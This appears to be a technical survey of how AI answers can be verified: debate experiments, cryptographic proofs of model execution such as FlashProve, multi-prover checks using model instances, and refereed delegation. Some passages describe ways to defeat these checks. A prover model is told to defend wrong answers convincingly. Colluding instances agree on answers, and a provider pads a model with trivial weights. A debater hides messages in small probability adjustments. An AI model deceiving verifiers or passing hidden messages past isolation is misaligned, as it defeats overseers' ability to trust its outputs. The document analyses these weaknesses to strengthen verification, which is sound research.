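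Under the same assumptions, a person who multiplied the matrices directly would be right only 93.8% of the time and could miss the first target. The advantage of small checks depends on how hard the full multiplication is. When Zhang and colleagues halve its assumed difficulty, direct multiplication also meets both targets.

For some reviews, no number of checks can reliably both reject false claims and accept true ones. In the earlier example, an organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. If there are 100 requirements and the person checking them is right 90% of the time, the organiser must require 332 passed checks to reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%. The guaranteed chance that a true claim passes them all is then only 0.9³³², which is less than one in a thousand trillion. Allowing a few failures would not solve the problem, because the person's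 mistakes could easily hide the extra failures that a single conflict causes.

Mathematics can supply q, as it does for Freivalds' test, but a and c have to come from knowledge of the model and the person. The bound c has to hold for every reply a dishonest model might give, including accurate replies arranged to confuse the reader, so an average success rate in a trial is not enough to establish it. Zhang and colleagues have not tested their assumptions on people.

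### Experiments with human and model judges

Zhang and colleagues summarise experiments from 2023 and 2024 by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues, which compared debate with "consultancy", where one model or person argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, both human and model judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters. In the experiments with human consultants, many errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opposing debater would have had a reason to bring up.

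Dividing an argument among several people has worked less well. In a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable. Debate protocols that end with a human ruling on one step depend on such judgements.

The newest of these experiments, by Zhang and colleagues, used one prover and a model as the verifier. The prover answered a question and listed claims that supported the answer, and the verifier could accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest part. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. Of the answers that the verifier accepted without the prover ever changing them, 93.5% were correct, compared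 with 51.1% of the rest. For GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, the figures were 97.6% and 62.8%. For a pair of Gemini models, the difference was only 6.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

The researchers then told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on every question. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked for a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, an increase that could easily be due to chance. These results come from only one prover, given two sets of instructions.

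Haiku did much worse on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. It accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged but only 25% of the correct ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. When Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5's answers to the same questions, it accepted 73% of the correct ones and 37% of the wrong ones.

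## Does a cryptographic proof that a model ran show that its answer is right?

When one language model judges another's answers, no one can guarantee a limit on how often it will accept a wrong one. Cryptographers can prove a very low limit on errors when the claim being checked is instead that a particular model, given a particular input, produced a particular answer. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that produces such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters.

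### Arguments

FlashProve's proofs are arguments, which means that they are sound only against provers with limited computing power. The soundness condition is

for every prover P that takes at most T steps, every input x and every wrong answer y, Pr[V accepts (x, y) after hearing from P] ≤ s,

where T is more steps than any real computer could take. An interactive proof has to meet this condition without the limit T. In an argument, convincing evidence for false claims can exist, and users rely on no one being able to find it.

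In return, arguments can be very short. Theorists have strong evidence that, for some questions in NP, interactive proofs cannot be much shorter than the certificates. In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how to make arguments far shorter than the certificates. The prover rewrites a proof so that errors are easy to find, then commits to it with a short fingerprint.

### Spreading an error across the whole proof

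The rewriting relies on the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in the same year. It states that anyone with an ordinary proof can rewrite it as a table that a verifier can test by reading a fixed number of entries at random positions, however long the proof is. If the claim is true, the honest table always passes. If the claim is false, every possible table fails with probability at least 1/2, and k independent tests reduce the chance of accepting it to at most 1/2ᵏ. Woodcock and colleagues quote an illustration from *Quanta* in which a million people share a restaurant bill, and someone can rewrite the bill so that a few queries are enough to check the total.

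Polynomials make this possible. Suppose two entries in a proof should be 3 and 5. The rewritten proof lists the values, modulo 97, of the straight line 3 + 2X for every X from 0 to 96, with the original entries at X = 0 and X = 1. If a cheat changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes 3 + 3X, which agrees with the correct line only at X = 0, so one wrong entry becomes 96 wrong entries out of 97. A cheat could also send a table that is not close to any line, and verifiers catch this with random tests similar to Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's addition test.

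### Committing with a hash tree

The table is longer than the original proof, so sending all of it would save no communication. But if the prover kept the table and only answered questions about it, the prover could invent each entry after hearing the question. Kilian's prover therefore commits to the table first, using a method Ralph Merkle had devised.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, often 256 bits long, and a good one makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. For a table with eight entries, the prover hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, and finally one, called the root. To reveal entry 6 later, the prover sends it with three hashes: the hash of entry 5, the one that covers entries 7 and 8, and the one that covers entries 1 to 4. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and compares the result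 with the original root. For a table with a trillion entries, the prover sends only 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes, with each entry it reveals.

The full argument has five steps:

1. The verifier picks a hash function and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover writes out the table, builds the hash tree and sends the root.
3. The verifier picks random positions in the table.
4. The prover reveals the entries at those positions, with the hashes that connect them to the root.
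5. The verifier recomputes the root and applies the PCP test to the entries.

To change an entry after step 2, a cheating prover would need two inputs with the same hash. Such pairs exist because there are more possible inputs than hashes. A prover with unlimited computing power could find them, but for a good 256-bit hash function, the search takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A billion machines, each computing a trillion hashes per second, would need about ten billion years. A flaw in the hash function could make the search much faster, so the function is part of the trusted base.

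### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

Kilian's verifier has to take part in the dialogue, and the dialogue convinces no one else. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to remove the verifier from dialogues whose questions are purely random, and in 1994 Silvio Micali applied it to Kilian's argument. The prover hashes the claim together with the root and uses that hash to choose the positions. If the prover alters the table, the root changes, and so do the positions. The argument becomes a single message that anyone can check at any time.

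Cryptographers call a short message of this kind a SNARK, a "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Of knowledge" means that a successful prover must have the certificate, not just show that one exists.

The Fiat–Shamir method lets a cheating prover make repeated attempts in private. In the sumcheck example, the prover had to hope that the verifier would pick one particular number. If the number comes from a hash of the prover's polynomial, the prover can try different polynomials until one hashes to the number that lets it pass the check. With only 97 possible numbers, this takes about 97 attempts, so designers need a much smaller soundness error. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models with an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ in each round. A cheating prover that could try 2⁶⁰ hashes would still have only about a 2⁻⁴³ chance of success, or one in nine trillion.

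This calculation assumes that the hash function behaves like a random oracle, so that its output for each new input is unrelated to everything else. But a real hash function is a short public program that other programs can run. Goldwasser and Yael Kalai used this fact in 2003 to build artificial protocols that are sound with a live verifier but insecure when any hash function replaces it. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the problem also affects a widely used type of argument, based on Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's layer-by-layer protocol. They constructed programs that compute the hash function themselves, so the "random" questions are no longer independent of the computation being tested. A prover can then get a false output for such a program accepted. The attack works for any hash function and does not depend on a flaw in it. It requires a specially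 constructed program, so it is most dangerous when the prover can choose the program.

Kaltofen proposes a different source of questions for AI provers, a public server that issues random bits. In Kaltofen's protocol for determinants, the prover states the determinant, the verifier then picks a random prime p, and the later steps check the answer only modulo p. The determinant of [1 2; 3 4] is −2, but a prover that knew p would be 97 could claim 95 and pass every later check, because 95 and −2 differ by 97. To prevent this, the prover deposits each part of its proof with the server before the server issues the next random bits, and the verifier can later confirm the order from the time stamps. The verifier must then trust the server, since a prover that learned the bits early could cheat.

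An outside source of randomness also stops a cheat from trying repeatedly in private until the random choice is favourable. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system by Lim and Yong that saves work by proving only a few randomly chosen blocks of a language model's computation. If a hash chose the blocks, a cheat could find a favourable selection in 12.5 milliseconds.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 to 17 billion of them for each token, a word or part of a word. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For a text x and a next token y, the standard proof then establishes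 that

the prover knows weights W that match the commitment, and the model with weights W gives y its highest score after x.

The proof hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Like Kilian's argument, it uses hash trees, random openings and tables based on polynomials. But the prover commits to several tables in turn, with random challenges in between, which takes much less computation than writing out a full PCP.

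Solberg's Sable uses similar tools but makes different compromises:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Generated tokens checked | one by default | the whole reply |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Checking time on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
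| Proving time compared with running the model | about 72 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |

The proving times have different baselines. FlashProve's is compared with the GPU time that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, needs to process the same text, and the ratio rose to about 94 at the heaviest load tested. Sable's is compared with Solberg's own software for running the model.

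FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. With 24 processor threads, a user can check a proof in 17 seconds instead of 21. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.

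Both systems prove the behaviour of a modified model. Ordinary language models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors depend on the order of operations, but a proof needs exact whole numbers. FlashProve therefore uses an integer version of the model. According to Solberg, the integer model's top choice of token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If these differences occurred independently at 6.8% of positions, the two models would agree on every token of a 100-token reply less than once in 1,000 times. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from conventional floating-point software matched the integer model's top choice at every position.

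To use the standard proof, a provider would therefore have to serve the integer version. FlashProve also has an optional policy that checks every token of a reply but allows some tokens other than the model's top choice. Passing it does not show how the text was produced. Neither policy checks random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their wording. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes for the shorter reply.

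### Which parts have a formal proof

FlashProve comes with two verifiers, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. Researchers proved in Lean that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ verifier has no such proof, though it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test.

The program that generates the proofs has no formal guarantee either. A bug in it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could reveal information about the weights. Song notes that the Lean proof of zero knowledge covers single requests but not yet batches, which FlashProve uses to reach its reported speed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the time a proof takes could also leak information, a risk this version does not address.

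Claude helped optimise the system, and Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. Someone has to read the Lean statements to find out, just as they would have to read the statement of a theorem Claude had proved.

### A valid proof of a wrong answer

A proof of execution shows that y = M(x), where M is the committed model. It does not show that y is correct.

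Take the small network that Amit and colleagues trained to find greatest common divisors. Suppose its owner publishes a commitment C to the weights, and a user asks about 252 and 198. The network answers 9, and the owner, who is honest, proves it:

1. The owner runs the network and records every intermediate number.
2. The owner writes this record as a table, commits to it with a hash tree, and reveals the entries that the Fiat–Shamir hash selects.
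3. The user's verifier tests those entries against C, the input (252, 198) and the output 9, and accepts.

The verifier is right to accept, because the network with commitment C does give 9 for this input. If the verifier rejected, the proof system would not be complete. But 9 is the wrong answer, since the greatest common divisor is 18.

After the first training method, about 12 in every 1,000 of the network's answers were wrong. If each answer came with a proof of execution, the user's verifier would accept all 12, but the verifier that requires Bézout coefficients would reject them. The proof of execution has a tiny soundness error, but its specification is only that M produced the answer, which is also true of M's wrong answers.

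The same limit applies to proofs for reward models, which score other models' replies. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) built such proofs in *VRMaaS*. In their example, a marketplace pays workers based on these scores, so the workers want evidence that the scores come from the agreed model. Liao and colleagues explicitly do not claim to prove that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. They also found that an ordinary proof of execution stayed valid after they changed details such as which request the score belonged to. Their own system ties these details to the proof and rejected all the substitutions they tested.

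### When the program is itself a checker

A proof of execution establishes that an answer is correct when the program that ran is a sound checker for the user's question. Suppose the program V checks a claimed greatest common divisor using Bézout coefficients. An honest prover can show that it knows coefficients for which V accepts 18 as the answer for 252 and 198. No coefficients make V accept 9, so a prover could support that answer only by breaking the proof system. The statement being proved does not involve the model that found the answer. If the checker is randomised and has its own soundness error, that error adds to the proof system's, and the checker must make its random choices after the prover has fixed its answer.

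The user could have run V directly, which would be simpler for two small numbers. An argument is useful when the certificate is very long or secret. Checking a long Lean proof, for example, can take many hours of processor time. In principle, someone could run a Lean checker once inside a SNARK, using a great deal of computation, and everyone else could then check a short message. A company could also prove that its model had found a proof that Lean accepts, without publishing the proof. In both cases, people would still have to judge whether the formal statement was the right one.

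A proof that a correct algorithm produced the answer also shows that the answer is right, as in the doubly efficient proofs that let a weak computer delegate work to a strong one. If the program M is Euclid's algorithm instead of a trained network, y = M(x) implies that y is the greatest common divisor of the numbers in x.

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, apply this idea to rules that an authority has published in exact form. An AI system returns an answer y to an input x with a machine-checkable proof that the pair satisfies the rule, and the user records a commitment to both before acting on the answer. Their case studies include tax calculations and the behaviour of self-driving vehicles. The paper leaves open whether the rule is right and the inputs are genuine, so a correct calculation from a forged receipt would pass.

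### What proofs of execution are good for

If evaluators have found a model to be 99% accurate on some kind of question, a proof of execution lets a customer confirm that this model, and not a cheaper substitute, produced the answer. The 99% figure then applies to the model the customer used, but it is an average over many questions and doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right.

Anthropic suggests that evaluators could use proofs to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public receives, and that companies could use them to detect an attacker who had altered replies on a server. It also suggests that proofs could help regulators check that providers serve only approved models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes the company as saying that proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

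Ticong points out that all these uses require a commitment from someone the user trusts. If only the provider supplies it, the user learns only that some fixed set of weights gave the answer. Song describes an attack by Gong, Liu and Li in which a provider fills a nominally large network with weights that make most of its computation trivial. The provider can still truthfully prove that the committed weights produced the answer.

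Proving every reply would take too much computation for most services, but providers could prove a random sample. Song suggests proving about 1% of replies, chosen after the provider has committed to them all. At FlashProve's usual ratio, this would take about 0.72 times as much GPU time as processing the prompts, instead of 72 times. A provider that had swapped the model for 500 replies would have less than a 1% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of escaping detection. But a customer who cared about one particular reply would have only a 1% chance of getting a proof for it.

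Hardware attestation adds much less overhead than a cryptographic proof. *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that some AI chips can attest to the software they are running. On an H100, the protected mode that makes this possible reduces throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one, according to figures that Song cites. Users have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's security, which a cryptographic proof does not require.

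## Can other instances of the same model serve as the check?

A proof of execution accepts a model's wrong answers along with its right ones, so many users try something simpler. They ask several instances of the model (separate runs with the same weights) the same question and trust the majority answer. In theory, instances of one model can check each other with a proven soundness error, but only if the verifier asks them different questions, prevents them from communicating and uses a fixed rule to test whether their replies are consistent. Majority voting doesn't meet these conditions, because every instance gets the same question and the user only counts the answers.

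### Why a vote is not sound

Suppose a model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, which is 18, and it answers 9 in 60% of runs and 18 in the other 40%. If 101 instances vote, 9 wins about 98% of the time. Extra instances make the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong, and the user doesn't know which it is. In the worst case, every instance gives the same wrong answer and the vote for it is unanimous, so voting has a soundness error of 1.

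Asking a second instance to review the first has a similar weakness. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, studies software projects in which one family of models writes the code, defends it and tests it. Let b(x) be the probability that the writer makes a certain kind of error on task x, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over all tasks,

Pr[an error gets through] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

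The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the writer tends to make errors on the same tasks where the reviewer tends to miss them. Suppose the writer's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate both average 10%. With no covariance, errors get through on 1% of tasks. But if the writer always fails on one particular tenth of the tasks and the reviewer always misses those errors, the covariance is 9% and errors get through on 10% of tasks, so the review catches none of them. Ghanem points out that giving the review to a different team or company does not remove the covariance if it uses the same model.

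### Provers that may agree in advance

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, found a way to use two provers without assuming that they make different errors. The provers can have unlimited computing power, and before the questioning starts they can agree on a strategy and share a list of random numbers. After that, neither can send the other a message or see what the verifier says to the other. A verifier V has to meet two conditions:

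- If the claim is true, there are honest provers P₁* and P₂* for which Pr[V accepts] ≥ 2/3.
- If the claim is false, Pr[V accepts] ≤ 1/3 for every pair of provers P₁ and P₂.

Ben-Or and colleagues compare the verifier to an interrogator who questions two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects have worked hard on a joint alibi, but they can't anticipate every question or hear each other's replies.

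The soundness condition covers every pair of provers, including two copies of the same program. Instances of one model share their training, which can lead them to make the same errors. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because soundness already allows for the worst strategy two provers could have agreed on. But the guarantee can fail if the provers communicate during the questioning.

### Checking a colouring with two instances

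Suppose the claim is the one from the zero-knowledge example, that three colours are enough to give the two ends of every line in a network different colours. The network has m lines, and the provers are two instances, A and B. In each round, the verifier does the following:

1. It picks a line at random, and then one of the line's two ends at random.
2. It asks A for the colours of both ends.
3. It asks B for the colour of the chosen end, without saying which line it picked.
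4. It accepts if A's two colours differ and B's colour matches the one A gave for that end.

If the claim is true, A and B can agree on a valid colouring in advance and will always pass.

Now suppose the claim is false. B's strategy fixes a colour for every point it might be asked about, so it amounts to a colouring of the whole network. (If B chooses at random, the argument applies to each possible outcome.) No valid colouring exists, so at least one line has ends to which B gives the same colour. The verifier picks such a line with probability at least 1/m. If A then gives both ends the same colour, the verifier rejects. If A gives them different colours, at least one differs from B's, and the verifier has asked B about that end with probability at least 1/2. Therefore

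Pr[the verifier rejects a false claim] ≥ 1/m × 1/2 = 1/(2m).

The smallest network that cannot be coloured this way has four points, with a line between each pair. It has six lines, so each round exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/12. The provers can keep the probability at exactly 1/12 if B calls points 1 to 4 red, green, blue and blue, and A gives the same colours except for the line between points 3 and 4, where it answers "blue, red". The verifier then catches them only if it picks that line and asks B about point 4. After 53 rounds with fresh random choices, their chance of never being caught is below 1%.

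A single solver that sees both questions can always avoid being caught. If it is asked about the line between points 3 and 4 and also about point 4, it can answer "blue, red" and "red". This works for any line in any network, because the solver only has to name two different colours for the line and repeat the matching one for the point. The soundness error is therefore 1, however many rounds there are.

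*Label Cover and 2-Prover 1-Round Game* (O'Donnell and Chen, 2005) describes the same kind of test for logical formulas. One prover gives values for the three variables in a random clause, and the other gives the value of one of them. If every assignment violates at least a fraction ε of the clauses, a round exposes a false claim with probability at least ε/3. The PCP theorem makes it possible to rewrite formulas so that ε stays above a fixed constant, however long the formula is.

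The rounds have to take place one after another. Uriel Feige showed why with a game in which the verifier tosses a coin for each of two provers, A and B, and shows each prover only its own coin. To win, both must name the same coin and say correctly how it landed. They can win at most half the time, because one of them has to guess. If the verifier plays two games at once, they can still win both half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for separate games. They do this by both naming A's coin in one game and B's coin in the other, and each assuming that those two coins landed the same way. In 1995 Ran Raz proved that the chance of winning every simultaneous game still shrinks exponentially as the number of games grows, but it can shrink more slowly than for separate rounds. Putting all 53 colouring questions into one prompt would therefore not give the same guarantee as 53 rounds.

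### Frozen weights as a fixed oracle

A prover in a long conversation can adapt each reply to the earlier questions. In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser considered an oracle that can't do this, because its reply to every possible question is fixed before the verifier asks anything. They showed that such an oracle can prove the same claims as several provers can.

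An oracle can replace the provers if the verifier includes in each question the number of the prover it is meant for and the messages that prover has received so far. One table can then hold every prover's replies. Two provers can also replace an oracle, as Babai, Fortnow and Lund show in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. The verifier puts all its questions to one prover, then repeats a random one to the other. The second prover receives only that question, so its possible replies form a fixed table. If the first prover's answer to any of the N questions differs from the table, the verifier detects this with probability at least 1/N. In Fortnow and colleagues' own proof, the honest provers all give identical answers, so copies of one program could play every part.

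A language model with frozen weights can come close to being a fixed oracle. If each question goes to a new instance with an empty context, and the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the reply depends only on the prompt. This simplifies the colouring check. The verifier picks a random line, asks for the colour of each end in a separate context, and accepts if the colours differ. The model's replies form one colouring of the whole network, so each round exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/m, or 1/6 for the network with four points. The two prompts must have the same form. If one asked about "the first end" and the other about "the second end", the model could pass every time by answering "red" to one and "blue" to the other.

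The weights also have to stay the same, but a provider could change them between questions. A public commitment to the weights, with a proof of execution for each reply, would prevent this unless the provider could break the cryptography.

Fresh contexts also make it hard for honest instances to give matching answers. A triangle has six valid colourings with three colours, and two instances that each picked one at random would agree on the colour of a given point only a third of the time. The honest instances need the same colouring in their prompts, which the rules allow as prior agreement. But a verifier who has the colouring can check every line without the instances.

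### When the certificate is too long to read

Two provers are more useful when the certificate is too long for anyone to read. A short program can describe a network with 2¹⁰⁰ points by computing, for any two points, whether a line joins them. Deciding whether three colours are enough for such a network is a problem in NEXP, which is like NP but allows exponentially long certificates.

The simple colouring check would not work here, because the verifier would almost never pick the one bad line. Babai and colleagues use polynomials to spread each error widely, then combine random tests with a version of sumcheck. They proved that MIP = NEXP, where MIP is the class of questions with multi-prover proofs. A single prover can handle only PSPACE, which most theorists believe is smaller than NEXP. Babai and colleagues attribute the difference to a single prover's ability to adapt its answers to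 earlier questions, which an oracle lacks.

The theorem assumes honest provers that may be impossible to build. To prove that the network with 2¹⁰⁰ points has a colouring, the provers would first have to find one. Fortnow and colleagues note that even provers able to answer every question in NEXP might not be powerful enough, because they have to produce a particular certificate, not just determine that one exists. For questions that an algorithm can settle in exponential time, Babai and colleagues showed that exponential-time provers are enough, but running them is still infeasible. Two instances of a language model can prove only what the model and its tools can work out. In *Verifiable computation using multiple provers* (2014), Blumberg, Thaler and colleagues began to study how efficient multi-prover proofs could be for computations that people actually outsource.

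The theorem also fails for some questions about outside information. Fortnow and colleagues constructed an oracle for which no multi-prover proof can establish that the oracle contains every string of a given length. The question of whether a lawyer would accept every clause of a contract has the same form. Two instances can agree in advance to treat a bad clause as acceptable, so their replies never conflict. The verifier would have to ask the lawyer about that clause, but the instances' replies may not reveal which clause it is.

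### Do real deployments meet the conditions?

For a multi-prover check to be sound, three conditions have to hold:

- The instances have no shared memory or other channel during the questioning.
- They cannot predict the verifier's questions.
- A fixed rule makes the final decision, and not a model.

Physicists have used the speed of light to keep provers isolated. Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, placed two provers 60 metres apart, each beside its own verifier. Light takes 200 nanoseconds to travel that far, and each round took at most 192, so neither prover could learn the other's question in time. The provers used a zero-knowledge version of the colouring check on a network with 588 points and 1,097 lines. They completed half a million rounds in about one second, which reduced a cheater's chance of success to at most e⁻¹⁰⁰.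 The proof of this bound does not cover provers that share quantum entanglement. The provers agreed in advance by design, as in *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (2025), where they store all the random numbers they will need before separating.

Language models reply too slowly for distance to keep them isolated. If a reply takes one second, the two computers would have to be about 300,000 kilometres apart. Software therefore has to enforce the isolation, and the user has to trust that software and the people who run it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on two disconnected computers can enforce the isolation themselves, but a customer of a hosted model cannot, because the provider receives both questions and could answer them together. The customer can still use the check to look for the model's errors, but has to trust the provider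 to keep the instances apart.

Many agent systems deliberately break the isolation by having one instance read another's answer and decide whether it is right. In the colouring check, this would mean showing B the line and the colours that A had given, so B could pass by repeating one of the colours. A shared folder or a saved memory is also a channel if one instance can write to it before the other replies. Identical instructions don't weaken soundness, because they count as prior agreement. Babai and colleagues mention a less obvious channel, the timing of the verifier's messages, and close it by fixing the schedule in advance.

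An ordinary program can make the questions unpredictable by drawing them with a random number generator. Using another instance of the model to choose them is riskier, because the provers may be able to predict its choices. If that instance never picked the line between points 3 and 4, the false claim about the four-point network would pass every time.

A few lines of code can apply the rule for the colouring, which only compares three colours. Replies in ordinary language are harder to compare, so developers may ask a third instance whether two replies agree. No one has proved a limit on how often that instance would miss a contradiction.

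Even a perfect comparison would not be enough for most questions. Suppose a model has learned the wrong year for a treaty. Separate instances can all give that year and work out from it how old each signatory was and how long the treaty lasted. Their replies never conflict, because a false date can be part of a consistent set of answers. The colouring check, by contrast, is sound because when the claim is false, no set of replies from the provers would pass every possible question. Gozon and Tian observe that people who probe a model with follow-up questions may still have very little idea whether its answer is correct.

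### Refereed delegation

Another method lets the provers communicate but requires at least one of them to be honest. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) presents it for customers who rent several servers to run the same program. If the servers agree, the customer accepts their answer. If they disagree, a referee finds the first step where their records differ and repeats only that step.

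For example, suppose two servers run Euclid's algorithm on 252 and 198, each time replacing a pair of numbers with the smaller number and the remainder:

| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 252, 198 | 252, 198 |
| Step 1 | 198, 54 | 198, 54 |
| Step 2 | 54, 36 | 54, 36 |
| Step 3 | 36, 18 | 36, 9 |
| Step 4 | 18, 0 | 9, 0 |

Server A answers 18 and server B answers 9. Their records first differ at step 3, so the referee divides 54 by 36, gets a remainder of 18 and rejects B's answer. In a longer program, the referee can find the first differing step by repeated halving, as in a debate, if the servers send it hashes of their states.

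*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to training and running neural networks. Its referee first finds the training step where two providers diverge, then the single operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. Repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Honest providers must get exactly the same numbers, but different chips may add in different orders and so round differently. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote software that always adds in the same order, which made a small Llama model about 60% slower on one type of GPU. They estimate that the whole method takes less than ten times the computation of running the program once, compared with at least 10,000 times for the cryptographic proofs available then. FlashProve has since reduced the figure for cryptographic proofs to about 72 times for one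 large model.

Refereed delegation cannot catch an error that both servers make. If both make the same mistake at step 3 and answer 9, the referee has no dispute to settle, so it checks nothing and the customer accepts 9. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the referee will accept a wrong output if every provider is dishonest. The method needs an honest party, and instances of the same model are a poor source for it because an input that misleads one instance may mislead them all. Even honest providers would show only that they ran the model correctly, and the model could still be wrong.

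The same weakness affects a promising way to compare AI models. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) gives the example of a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact, where testing one prediction requires an expensive experiment. In a simple version of the method, the researcher sends a random sample of proteins to two competing provers, who report what each model predicts and what really happens. If the provers disagree about any value, the researcher checks one disputed value, by experiment if necessary, and then relies on the prover who was right about it. A more elaborate version can pick a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, for any ε above 0, and still needs only one experiment, but in the worst case the provers need exponential time. If both provers report the same wrong result, the researcher never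 does the experiment that would expose it.

### Cross-examining copies of a debater

Debate also needs one honest party, but copies of the debaters can make it harder for the other party to lie. In cross-examination, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it, the debaters and the verifier can question independent copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate.

Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are really eight. She divides them into five "up to 11" and four "from 11 to 20". Each count is correct if it includes 11, so Bob loses whichever one he disputes. With cross-examination, Bob can first ask a separate copy of Alice, which doesn't know which count he will dispute, which group 11 belongs to. He then disputes the count for the other group, which is one too high without 11. If Alice later contradicts her copy, Bob can show the judge both replies.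 A judge could spot this trick without help, but may be unable to keep track of every definition in a long argument.

The copy acts as a second prover, questioned separately. With unlimited computing power and perfect play, cross-examination extends the class of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. In practice, Bob still has to recognise the error. If Alice and Bob are instances of the same model and both wrongly believe that 9 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, Bob won't object and no one will question a copy.

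Cross-examination also doesn't stop a debater from hiding messages in its answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for questions with random replies, in which one debater, Alice, states a probability at each step. The verifier has to tolerate small errors in these probabilities. When K = 1, so that the result is not very sensitive to any one reply, the verifier rejects a disputed probability only if its own estimate differs by at least 1/600. Alice can therefore encode a hidden message by adjusting her probabilities slightly, without losing the debate. Each step reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. If another instance of the model reads the transcript, it may receive information that the isolation was meant to withhold. Holland and colleagues propose checking for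 errors that persist over several steps, which limits this strategy but does not guarantee that the transcript carries no hidden message.

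## What happens when models check one another in practice?

When models check each other, they rarely use an interactive proof. Usually several models answer the same question and a program counts the votes, or one model reads another's answer and judges it. Neither method has a proven bound on its soundness error, so its value depends on how often the models fail on the same questions. Software engineers asked the same about human programmers in the 1980s.

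### Programs that fail together

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program from the same specification and the versions vote on every output. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate, but when their programs ran on a million random inputs, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem explains that Eckhardt and Lee had given a theoretical reason for this, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so even people who work separately tend to fail on them.

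Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the original entry test of 200 random inputs. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still helped: across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, a group averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program.

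The two results are compatible because voting removes failures unique to one program much better than failures that several programs share. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Averaged over all 48 programs, these shared failures come to 157 per program (18 × 419 / 48). The other 230 failures per program were almost all unique to one program, and most came from a single program that failed on 10,469 inputs.

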